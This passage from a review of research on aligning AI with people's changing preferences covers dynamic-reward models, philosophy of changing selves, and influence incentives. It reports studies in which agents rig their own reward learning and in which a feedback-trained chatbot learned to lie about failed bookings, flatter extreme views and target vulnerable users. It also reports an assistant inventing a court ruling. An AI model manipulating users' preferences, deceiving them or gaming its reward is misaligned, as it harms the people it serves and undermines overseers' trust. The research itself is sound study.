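The failure happened because training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. On the prediction task with DPO, forecasting did worse than retraining, although it was designed for prediction. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also say their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and almost all of the texts are in English.

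The paper describes its approach as neutral about values, but two of its three tasks count closeness to later centuries as progress. An AI that rejected a mistake from a later century would lose points on those tasks.

### Models more capable than their overseers

Retraining a model on people's comparisons of responses works only if people can judge those responses. Superalignment is the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than humans. In *A Moral Imperative*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues (2024) argue that superalignment has to be continual because values change. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose training data ended in early 2023, and used the law as an approximation of people's values.

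In June 2023, the US Supreme Court prohibited colleges from considering race in admissions. When researchers asked Gemini about this, it said the practice was still legal and cited a 2020 ruling, Trump v. Texas, that doesn't exist. After they told it about the real decision, it switched to supporting race-neutral policies. They also asked for Nvidia's share price in March 2024, which was about $875. Gemini predicted $330–$350, then $350–$370 after a hint about the AI boom.

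Both cases show outdated facts more clearly than outdated values. A court can change the law without changing what people think is fair, and a share price isn't a preference. Gemini also adapted to the ruling without retraining, once the news was in its prompt. The paper suggests remedies such as continual learning, live data and human review, but doesn't test any of them on a change in values.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific plan. A highly capable planner divides a hard task into parts that a human-level AI can solve and judge. The developer regularly realigns this human-level AI with people's current values. The planner then assembles the parts, and a separate program checks whether the result is correct. Training rewards the planner for correctness and for the human-level AI's approval of each part. New values therefore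 reach the planner through the human-level AI, which people can still supervise.

The plan depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that if the parts are aligned, the assembled whole will be too. They also give a counterexample, in which an agent booking dinner for a group has to ask what each person likes, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. Each part is harmless, but an agent that assembles them badly might book every restaurant on everyone's list before looking for one they all like. Some preferences also concern only the whole. For example, Alice may be happy with any one burger but not want seven in a week.

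Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how the planner can combine parts, keeping the parts complex enough that little of the difficulty lies in assembling them, and having the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole solution. They don't test the hypothesis. They also assume that an aligned human-level AI already exists and leave open whether the planner's internal goals would match its training objective.

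### Agents that keep learning at work

So far, the developer has controlled each round of training. An agent that keeps learning while it works could also change its own goals, even if the preferences of the people it serves stay the same.

An agent that learns from its work could become less aligned as a result. Developers can remove harmful examples from a training set, but nobody selects an agent's daily tasks with alignment in mind. For example, a shopping assistant that learns from completed sales might become pushier.

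Reflection could also change an agent's goals. An agent that asks whether a subgoal is worth pursuing may go on to question its main goals. It might then reinterpret many separate values as cases of one simpler value, which is called value systematisation. For example, Alice's assistant might decide that its rules about allergies and food bans are really about health, and start refusing desserts without being asked to. Such changes can be improvements, as when people extend moral concern to animals, but they are hard to predict. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent with a lasting memory can keep its conclusions after a conversation ends. If many copies share that memory, one copy's new goal could spread to the rest.

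These are mostly predictions, and how serious the risk is depends on how the agent stores what it learns. If it stores text notes, people can read them, may notice a worrying goal, and can delete it. Changes to the parameters are harder to inspect and, without a limit, could make the agent very different from the version developers tested. Tests before release would then reveal less about the agent people use. Developers could repeat the tests at intervals, but that would be expensive, and they would struggle to recreate months of an agent's memories in a laboratory.

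Continual learning could also help with alignment, because developers could correct bad behaviour soon after it appeared. They might repeat a little of the agent's original character training every day. Like a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, this would keep the agent closer to the version they had tested. But if people's preferences had changed since the training material was created, each session would bring back some of the old preferences.

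## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Suppose Alice's assistant knew exactly what she wanted in January, what she wants in June, and how anything it did would affect what she wants next. It still couldn't work out from this whether to order the burger, because she ranked the options differently in January than she does in June, and it can act on only one ranking. Carroll and colleagues assume this full knowledge throughout their analysis and still find no neat answer. They conclude that the difficulty comes from preference change itself, not from uncertainty about what people prefer.

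### A model in which the reward function can change

The usual model of a decision with several steps is a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

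Θ is the set of preference states the person could reach, and each preference state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T gives the probability of the next situation and the next preference state together:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The agent's action aₜ appears in this rule, so the agent can change the person as well as the situation.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person has different preferences. Alice's January reward function scores a burger that arrives in June, even if she will enjoy it by then. People often judge this way, such as when someone objects now to being manipulated in the future, even if she would be happy about it then.

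Let EU_θ(π) stand for the total reward that R_θ would give, on average, if the agent followed policy π for all H steps. A policy π* is optimal relative to θ if no other policy has a higher total under that one reward function:

$$EU_\theta(\pi^*) \ge EU_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every preference state the person could reach. Alice's problem is ambiguous because refusing fast food is best under her January preferences and delivering it is best under her June preferences. If both preference states had the same best policy, the assistant could follow it without choosing between them.

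In an ambiguous case, the designer has to choose a function U(ξ) that scores a whole history ξ of situations, preference states and actions. Carroll and colleagues prove that the designer can then rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a static reward function, provided each situation includes a record of everything before it. So standard methods can handle changing preferences, but only after the designer has chosen U.

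### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to his original state. These are the rewards for each step:

| Who scores the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

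Suppose the system adds up rewards moment by moment, scoring each step by the preference state Bob is in when it happens. If it shows him conspiracy theories at all H steps, the original Bob scores the opening step at −100 and the converted Bob scores each later step at 100. If it does nothing, it gets 10 per step:

$$-100 + 100(H-1) \quad \text{compared with} \quad 10H$$

Over two steps, converting Bob gives a total of 0 and leaving him alone gives 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so it converts him, because his original objection counts only once while his approval after the conversion counts at every later step.

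Even if Bob scored conversion at −10,000 instead of −100 to reflect how bad it would be for him, that score would protect him for at most 112 steps. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, the conspiracy theorist may do the same, and the two would keep changing their scores forever to outweigh each other. The sum also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both of them, which philosophers and economists dispute.

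We can't tell from the rewards and transitions alone that the system is wrong to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case in which both are the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the other system to convert Bob, yet any rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

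Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different and that a better model would include it, but they doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information from people in the form of rewards. They also don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want the trainer to leave her alone.

### The poet who dislikes being a poet

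A system that always followed a person's original preferences would be safe for Bob but not for Derek. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

An assistant that serves Derek's initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because the ambitious Derek rates that life highly. He ends up unhappy for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. Carroll and colleagues point out that the assistant would act the same way however unhappy he became, because it ignores the later Derek's preferences. An assistant that maximized the moment-by-moment sum, which gave the wrong result for Bob, would not push Derek into poetry.

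### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including two of their own. Several of the eight use the inaction policy (doing nothing) as a baseline.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Intuition | Existing practice it resembles | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total, with each step scored by the person's preference state at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time | Favours making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
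| Final reward | The total, scored by the last preference state | People judge best in hindsight | RLHF, in which people rate finished responses | Ignores all earlier objections, so it converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The total, scored by the first preference state | An agent that ignores changes has no reason to cause them | Learning a reward model once, then training an agent on it | Causes lock-in, and can still change the person, as with Derek |
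| Natural shifts reward | The total, with each step scored by the preference states the person would probably have had under inaction | People's views should develop as they would without AI | Research on recommender systems that discourages shifts in users' tastes | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as under inaction | With influence ruled out, satisfying each moment is safe | None (new proposal) | Often permits only inaction |
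| Myopic reward | The reward of the current step alone | An agent that ignores the future won't try to shape it | Recommender systems that look only at the next click, and some RLHF | Can still influence people, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The total, scored by one preference state the designer considers correct | Some states of mind judge better than others | Correcting for people's biases, or estimating what they would want if they knew more and thought faster | Somebody has to decide which state is correct, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
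| ParetoUD | Nothing in total; the agent looks for a policy that no preference state ranks below inaction | No version of the person should lose from the agent's existence | None (new proposal) | May permit only inaction |

The table below shows what each objective would lead the agent to do, starting from the original Bob and the ambitious Derek.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone |
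| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The final-reward agent lets Derek give up poetry at the last moment, presumably so that he becomes ambitious again in time to approve of his years as a poet. Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the agent does no harm in either case, but only because it does nothing, and it would do nothing for Diana either.

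ParetoUD combines two conditions. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every preference state expects at least as much from it as from inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one preference state without being worse for another. This allows the agent to influence the person in ways that every version of them would welcome, as a good tutor does.

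In the earlier example, Alice in January rated a salad +5, a refusal 0 and a burger −10. Suppose that in June she rates them +1, 0 and +8. The salad passes the test, but the burger fails because of her January rating. In effect, each preference state has a veto, and here the best option that passes is the salad, her first choice in January, even though she prefers the burger in June. If by June she would rather go hungry than eat another salad, only refusal passes.

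### Parfit on past desires

Philosophers discussed the same problem long before AI assistants, mostly as a question about how people should choose for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes the real case behind the poet example. From age 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. The desire then faded, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. He asks whether his past desire still gives him a reason to write poems, and notes that most of us would find that hard to believe. Unlike the Derek in the AI example, Parfit had only lost interest and didn't dislike being a poet.

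Parfit uses the case to argue against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to desires from every part of her life. A defender could say that past desires don't count because they are past. But then it is unclear why future desires, which the person doesn't have now either, should count as much as present ones.

Parfit treats desires that depend on value judgements separately, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security and status. If he gave both sets of values equal weight, he would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his middle-aged self. Parfit thinks the young man must give priority to his present values, because otherwise he would weigh what he finds worthless equally with what he finds justified.

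The young man might expect to grow wiser, but Parfit replies that if the young man believes a particular later view will be better justified, he already holds that view. It may still seem arrogant for him to assume that his present values are the right ones. Parfit finds this worry hard to settle, but argues that it would be a reason to give weight to the values of every well-informed and rational person, not just those of the young man's other selves.

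### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities, the numbers that stand for how much each self values an outcome. If option a has a certain result, its value is

$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i^a \, U_i^a$$

Here Uᵢᵃ is the utility self i would give to the result of option a, and αᵢᵃ is that self's weight. The weights for each option add up to 1.

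In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values independence, so she gives the police job a utility of 2 and the conservation job 6. But people often adopt values that suit their work, and she expects that after some years in the police she would give that job 18. If her future self as a police officer has weight α and her current self has weight 1 − α, the police job is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α, or 2 + 16α. The conservation job is worth 6 whatever the weights, because her values wouldn't change there. She should join the police only if α is greater than 1/4.

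Pettigrew suggests three grounds for giving another self more weight: it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, it shares more of her memories and beliefs, or its values are closer to hers. Weighting by closeness of values keeps an extreme future self from dominating the decision, because the more extreme its values, the further they are from the present self's and the less weight it gets. In Bob's case, this would reduce the weight of the conspiracy theorist's 100 points, but also of the energetic Diana's, since her numbers are the same.

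Pettigrew argues that people may give their earlier selves some weight, and are sometimes obliged to, because those selves made sacrifices that benefit them now. The philosopher Richard Brandt, by contrast, thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew's counterexample is Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music. She gave up time with friends to practise and to study, so that she could support herself while she played. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics at a university that accepted her because of that work. If the Alice of June is healthy because the Alice of January ate salads she didn't enjoy, the Alice of January has a similar claim on her.

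Pettigrew also rejects the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it", which is close to the intuition behind final reward. For example, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one. Her future gladness is a poor reason not to wait, because relying on it ignores what she values now and compares the options only from the viewpoint that one of them would create.

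Judging a choice by whether the person later prefers it to the alternative can mislead. A bleak novel might leave a reader so low that she rates it 2 and a cheerful novel 1. If she read the cheerful novel instead, she might rate it 9 and the bleak one 5. She would be glad of either choice, but the cheerful novel would leave her better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the same difficulty for governments that steer people's choices and then ask whether they approve, since some may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

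Like the real-time sum, the weighted average requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves. The weights also depend on which self is choosing. In January, Alice gives extra weight to selves who care about health, but in June she gives it to selves who care about pleasure. Pettigrew's method is for a person choosing for herself, so an assistant using it would still have to decide which self's weights to apply.

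### Binding oneself in advance

Alice's first instruction was an attempt to control her later self. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives an example with higher stakes. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit large estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that only his wife can cancel. He asks her to promise not to cancel it, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. In middle age, he does change his mind, and he tells her he releases her from the promise.

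Parfit compares this with someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can keep refusing because addiction impairs judgement. Temptation has the same effect on Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can't follow the Sirens' song. But nothing impairs the middle-aged Russian's judgement, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always cancel a promise made to him. Parfit thinks the wife could still regard herself as bound if she sees the young man she married and the man now asking as different selves, since the older self can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

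Pettigrew similarly distinguishes temptation from real change. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with how he acts on them. Brenda converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, then is fatally injured in an accident on the way home. When she asks for a priest, she is acting on her new values.

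*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) applies the story of Odysseus to AI systems and argues that a system should let people revise its values, but shouldn't accept every later request from someone who has predictably come under the influence of their surroundings. This protects people from foreseeable lapses, but a predictable change isn't necessarily a mistake. The young Russian also predicted his change of mind, and that doesn't show the older man was wrong.

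Binding also has a drawback when the future is uncertain. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes people who foresee temptation, and so value ways to bind themselves, from people who are unsure about the future, and so value flexibility. It suggests that offering people both options would help reveal which concern motivates them. In January, Alice's assistant could have asked whether her ban should still apply if her doctor's advice changed. She might have wanted the ban to protect her from cravings, but not to stop her from responding to good news.

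### Should the current self decide?

The best argument for obeying the Alice of June starts with her right to cancel a promise made for her own benefit. She is an adult, and if she is thinking clearly, she can end the ban. She also knows what has happened since January, including things she may never have told the assistant, and she is the one who will eat the dinner or go without. If the assistant refuses, it acts on the authority of the Alice of January, who can no longer reconsider.

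However, always obeying the current self would make self-binding impossible. In January, the current Alice wanted an assistant that would refuse her later. An assistant that always follows her latest instruction couldn't keep that agreement, because it would give in as soon as she asked. Parfit's argument doesn't settle the dispute, because it gives Alice a reason to act on the values she has at the time. It therefore supports both setting up the ban in January and ending it in June.

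Recent answers can also differ from earlier ones for no good reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to simplify how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but that it is hard to tell from choices alone why people changed.

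Parfit's and Pettigrew's views agree more about Alice's case than they first seem to. If she asks for a burger late at night because of a craving she foresaw, both views give the assistant grounds to refuse, since her January instruction may still express what she values. If she has calmly decided that she cares more about enjoying her food, the usual view of promises lets her end the ban. The two views mainly disagree about cases like the Russian's, in which someone foresees a sincere change of values and rejects it in advance. When Alice asked the assistant to refuse unhealthy food, she didn't say that she would be a different person if she stopped caring about her health.

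The assistant could therefore reasonably refuse the burger at night but let her cancel the ban the next morning. This would leave her in charge of the rule and still give it some force against cravings. It would sometimes delay a sincere change of mind by a few hours, which matters little for a burger but could matter a lot for a medical decision. It also relies on her morning judgement being her own, which is doubtful if the assistant has spent months shaping it.

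### Different people at different times

Serving a group raises a similar problem, because one decision can't suit everyone. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest that a series of decisions can do better by reflecting different people's values at different times, which they call *temporal pluralism*. The simplest version would satisfy each person a fair share of the time.

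In their framework, one function measures how well each person has done so far, another combines these measurements into a single score, and a filter selects when to measure. In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how many times so far each friend has had a preferred kind of restaurant. It then multiplies the counts from all the checks together, treating each friend at each check as a separate person.

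In a simple case, the assistant books twenty dinners for two friends, one who prefers Thai food and one who prefers Italian. If it alternates, the counts are 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, so the score is 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If it books ten Thai dinners and then ten Italian ones, the score is 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0. If the only check came at the end, both plans would score the same. Checking after every dinner would give every plan zero, because one friend always has to wait at the start. Choosing when to measure therefore also means choosing how long someone may reasonably be asked to wait.

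The same method could treat one person's successive selves as a group. An assistant might give Alice salads on weekdays and burgers on Saturdays, which would partly satisfy both of her preferences. But taking turns works only for choices that come up again. It wouldn't work for Aneri's career, because she can't be a police officer on alternate days, or for a donated kidney, which a hospital can give only once.

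A group's preferences and membership also change. Klassen and colleagues note that an AI system could contribute to these changes and might benefit from them, because a group with more uniform preferences is easier to satisfy. They present their framework as a starting point and leave open which scheme would suit which group. They also mention a proposal to align AI systems with social norms instead of combined preferences.

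### Acceptable help without a theory of the best help

Carroll and colleagues still think AI assistants may be able to help people whose preferences change. People already help friends, patients and students through such changes without agreeing on a theory of what is best for them, and usually in ways that others find acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare this with voting. Mathematicians have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property we would want, but societies still hold elections.

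The comparison is encouraging, but friends can judge each case as it comes. They know that Bob's conversion would be a disaster and that Diana usually thanks people for getting her off the couch. Developers have to train one system for millions of people, and Carroll and colleagues think it will often be too hard to design a single objective that produces acceptable behavior in every situation. They see a trade-off. A system that helps only in ways a person would welcome in every preference state may do very little, but judging which kinds of influence are acceptable may mean judging wrongly. If a system could do nothing that a person would welcome in every preference state, they suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

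## When the agent shapes the preferences it follows

An agent that tracks a person's preferences acts on each estimate, and its actions help shape the preferences it measures next.

Suppose Alice would ideally spend $15 on dinner, and her assistant knows this exactly. It always picks a restaurant that costs 10% more than her ideal, and each meal moves her ideal a tenth of the way towards what she paid. Her ideal rises by 1% per order and reaches $30 after 70 orders. The assistant's estimate was right before every order, so checking its accuracy would never reveal a problem.

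Frequent updates don't remove this difficulty. Carroll and colleagues point out that if an agent has locked someone into certain preferences, retraining its reward model may change nothing, because the person will express the same preferences again.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that an agent influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues again use the inaction policy as the baseline. Each possible sequence of preference states has some probability under inaction, and a policy π influences the person if it changes any of those probabilities:

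$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \;\ne\; P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. If even one optimal policy does not, there is no influence incentive, because the agent can do equally well without influencing her.

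This definition includes side effects. For example, an agent rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, but its objective still creates an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change people. Some earlier definitions counted only cases where the agent could gain from the change itself.

The definition also doesn't separate good influence from bad. A tutor influences a pupil by getting her to enjoy algebra when she would otherwise have kept hating it, just as an app influences her by getting her hooked on gambling. Comparing either case with inaction shows that the agent changed her preferences, but not whether she is better off.

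An agent can change a person's preferences even by doing nothing. Suppose Alice has relied on her assistant for six months to keep to her diet. If it goes silent in June, she may miss its encouragement and come to want burgers more than she ever did. If she had never had the assistant, she might have gone on eating burgers occasionally and thought little about them. Either situation could serve as the baseline for judging the assistant's influence, and the same behaviour in June could count as influence relative to one but not the other.

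Some systems have no option that counts as doing nothing. A news feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They still find inaction useful as a baseline for theory, and argue that developers should be especially careful about influence where this baseline is hard to define.

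### Planning further ahead

Real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, is an obvious objective for continual alignment. Whether it gives the agent an incentive to influence those preferences depends partly on the planning horizon, which is how many future steps the agent considers. Some researchers have recommended short horizons to prevent influence, while others have found cases where a longer horizon removed it.

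An example from the appendix to Carroll and colleagues' paper shows how both can be right. An agent earns 1 point per step if it leaves a person's preferences alone. It can instead take two steps to change them, losing 10 points on each step. After that it earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on.

| Steps in the plan | Total with influence | Total without | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 (preferences not yet changed) | 1 | Leave the person alone |
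| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave the person alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave the person alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave the person alone |

In this example, a longer horizon makes influence possible, because the agent needs two steps to change the person. It can also make influence worthwhile, because the agent has time to recover what it loses by doing so. But a longer horizon can include long-term losses, which here outweigh the gains from the sixteenth step onwards. A developer who shortens the horizon to prevent one kind of influence may therefore leave out the long-term losses from another.

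If the gains never run out, influence always wins in the end. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems with a finite number of situations and actions, under these conditions:

- The person has only two possible preference states, and chance plays no part in what happens.
- The person's preferences change only if the agent takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and they never change back.
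- After the change, the agent can earn a higher average reward per step over an unlimited future than it could by never causing the change. The difference has to exceed some fixed positive amount.

Under these conditions, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough, because the reward lost by changing the person is limited while the gain grows with every step. Suppose a news feed earns 5 points per item from a reader as she is and would earn 6 if it changed her preferences, but changing them would lose it 1,000 points. The feed would make up that loss after 1,000 items, which takes 20 days at 50 items a day.

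The theorem shows the same pattern as Bob's case, where even a very large initial objection protected him for only a limited time. It doesn't prove that every far-sighted assistant would manipulate its user, because real people have more than two preference states, act partly by chance and can change back. It also doesn't guarantee that training would find the optimal policy.

Even a recommender with the shortest possible horizon can influence its users, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A reader who still trusts the feed initially engages more with a misleading headline than with ordinary news, but afterwards she is disillusioned and engages less with everything the feed shows. A recommender that considers only the next click shows her the clickbait, while one that always plans at least two steps ahead shows her ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to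 reduce clickbait, and tests supported the idea. But a recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might also learn to make people addicted.

Another design replans at every step, but scores the whole plan by the preferences the person has now:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1})\right]$$

The subscript on R stays at t throughout the plan, so the agent gets no credit for making her easier to satisfy later. If her preferences do change, the agent follows the new ones. An agent designed this way would leave Bob alone in the earlier conspiracy example. But it would show clickbait to a trusting reader however far ahead it planned, because the reader's later disillusionment doesn't count in the score. It would also push Derek into poetry, then let him stop once he hated it.

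### Learning a reward function while acting on it

The analysis so far assumed that the agent knows what people want and how they change. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that has to learn its reward function while already acting on it. Its learning process is a rule that turns everything it has done and observed into probabilities for different reward functions. They define two desirable properties:

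- A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to learn, on average.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't alter, so the agent can discover the answer but not help to create it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

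In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier, so the banker reward function gives 10 points and the doctor reward function gives 1. If the parents are certain to agree, with equal chances of either answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the parents instead answer independently, each with equal chances of either answer, the process is still unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on which parent the child asks.

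Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The process is riggable because the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 point, under both reward functions, for asking the mother.

| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Goal the child adopts | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
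| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother loses a point whichever goal is right. The child asks her anyway because it scores each option by the goal that option gives it, so asking her scores 9 and the alternative scores 1. Alice's assistant would have the same incentive if it knew that she asks for burgers at night and salads in the morning, found burgers easier to deliver, and could choose when to ask. It might even accept a loss to ask at night.

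Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions would make the agent accept one.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid where each move lost them 0.1 points, and treated the mother's answer as correct. When an agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it still asked her before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 points instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either of them, because the answer would have left it with the less rewarding goal. It went for the money instead and counted this as 4.9 points, although its true score was −0.1.

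An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

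Their remedy is to base the reward function on what people would have said if the agent hadn't interfered. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal people would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent could still write its own note, but that would give it no information about what people would have written. This remedy needs a baseline much like the inaction policy, so it has the same problem when someone has come to depend on the agent.

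Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that for such a process to work, designers have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They add that a learning process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious problem for continual alignment, which relies on people correcting the agent as they change. If Alice can correct her assistant in June, the assistant may be able to benefit by steering her correction. To rule that out, someone would have to decide in January what will count as evidence of her preferences in June.

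### Experiments with simulated people

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to please its users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation. The original model behaved well in almost all of them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training:

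- With users who wanted to do something dangerous, such as take drugs, it learned to encourage them.
- With users who wanted to book a trip when the booking tool had failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to put them off travelling.
- With users who were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
- With users who asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

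These are different kinds of failure. Agreeing with someone's politics exploits a preference they already have, while a false confirmation works because the user can't see that it is false. The advice to undecided users comes closest to changing what people want. However, the experimenters arranged for those users to enjoy the harmful choice and give better ratings afterwards, and they describe this setup as unrealistic.

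In the conversations about dangerous wishes, the chatbot learned to single out vulnerable users even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. It recognised these users from background details and gave everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking.

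These results all came from plans of only one or two steps. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The experiment therefore supports the warning about short horizons but doesn't test the theorem about long ones.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who picked items from a feed and whose tastes gradually drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. They compared three recommenders: one that was short-sighted, one that planned ahead, and one that planned ahead but earned extra reward for items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random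 recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the extra reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without the extra reward got the most engagement by moving users towards a narrow range of tastes. The items they eventually chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Adding the extra reward largely prevented this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers trained that recommender on the measures in the last two columns, so its high scores there are unsurprising, and the drop in engagement is the more informative result.

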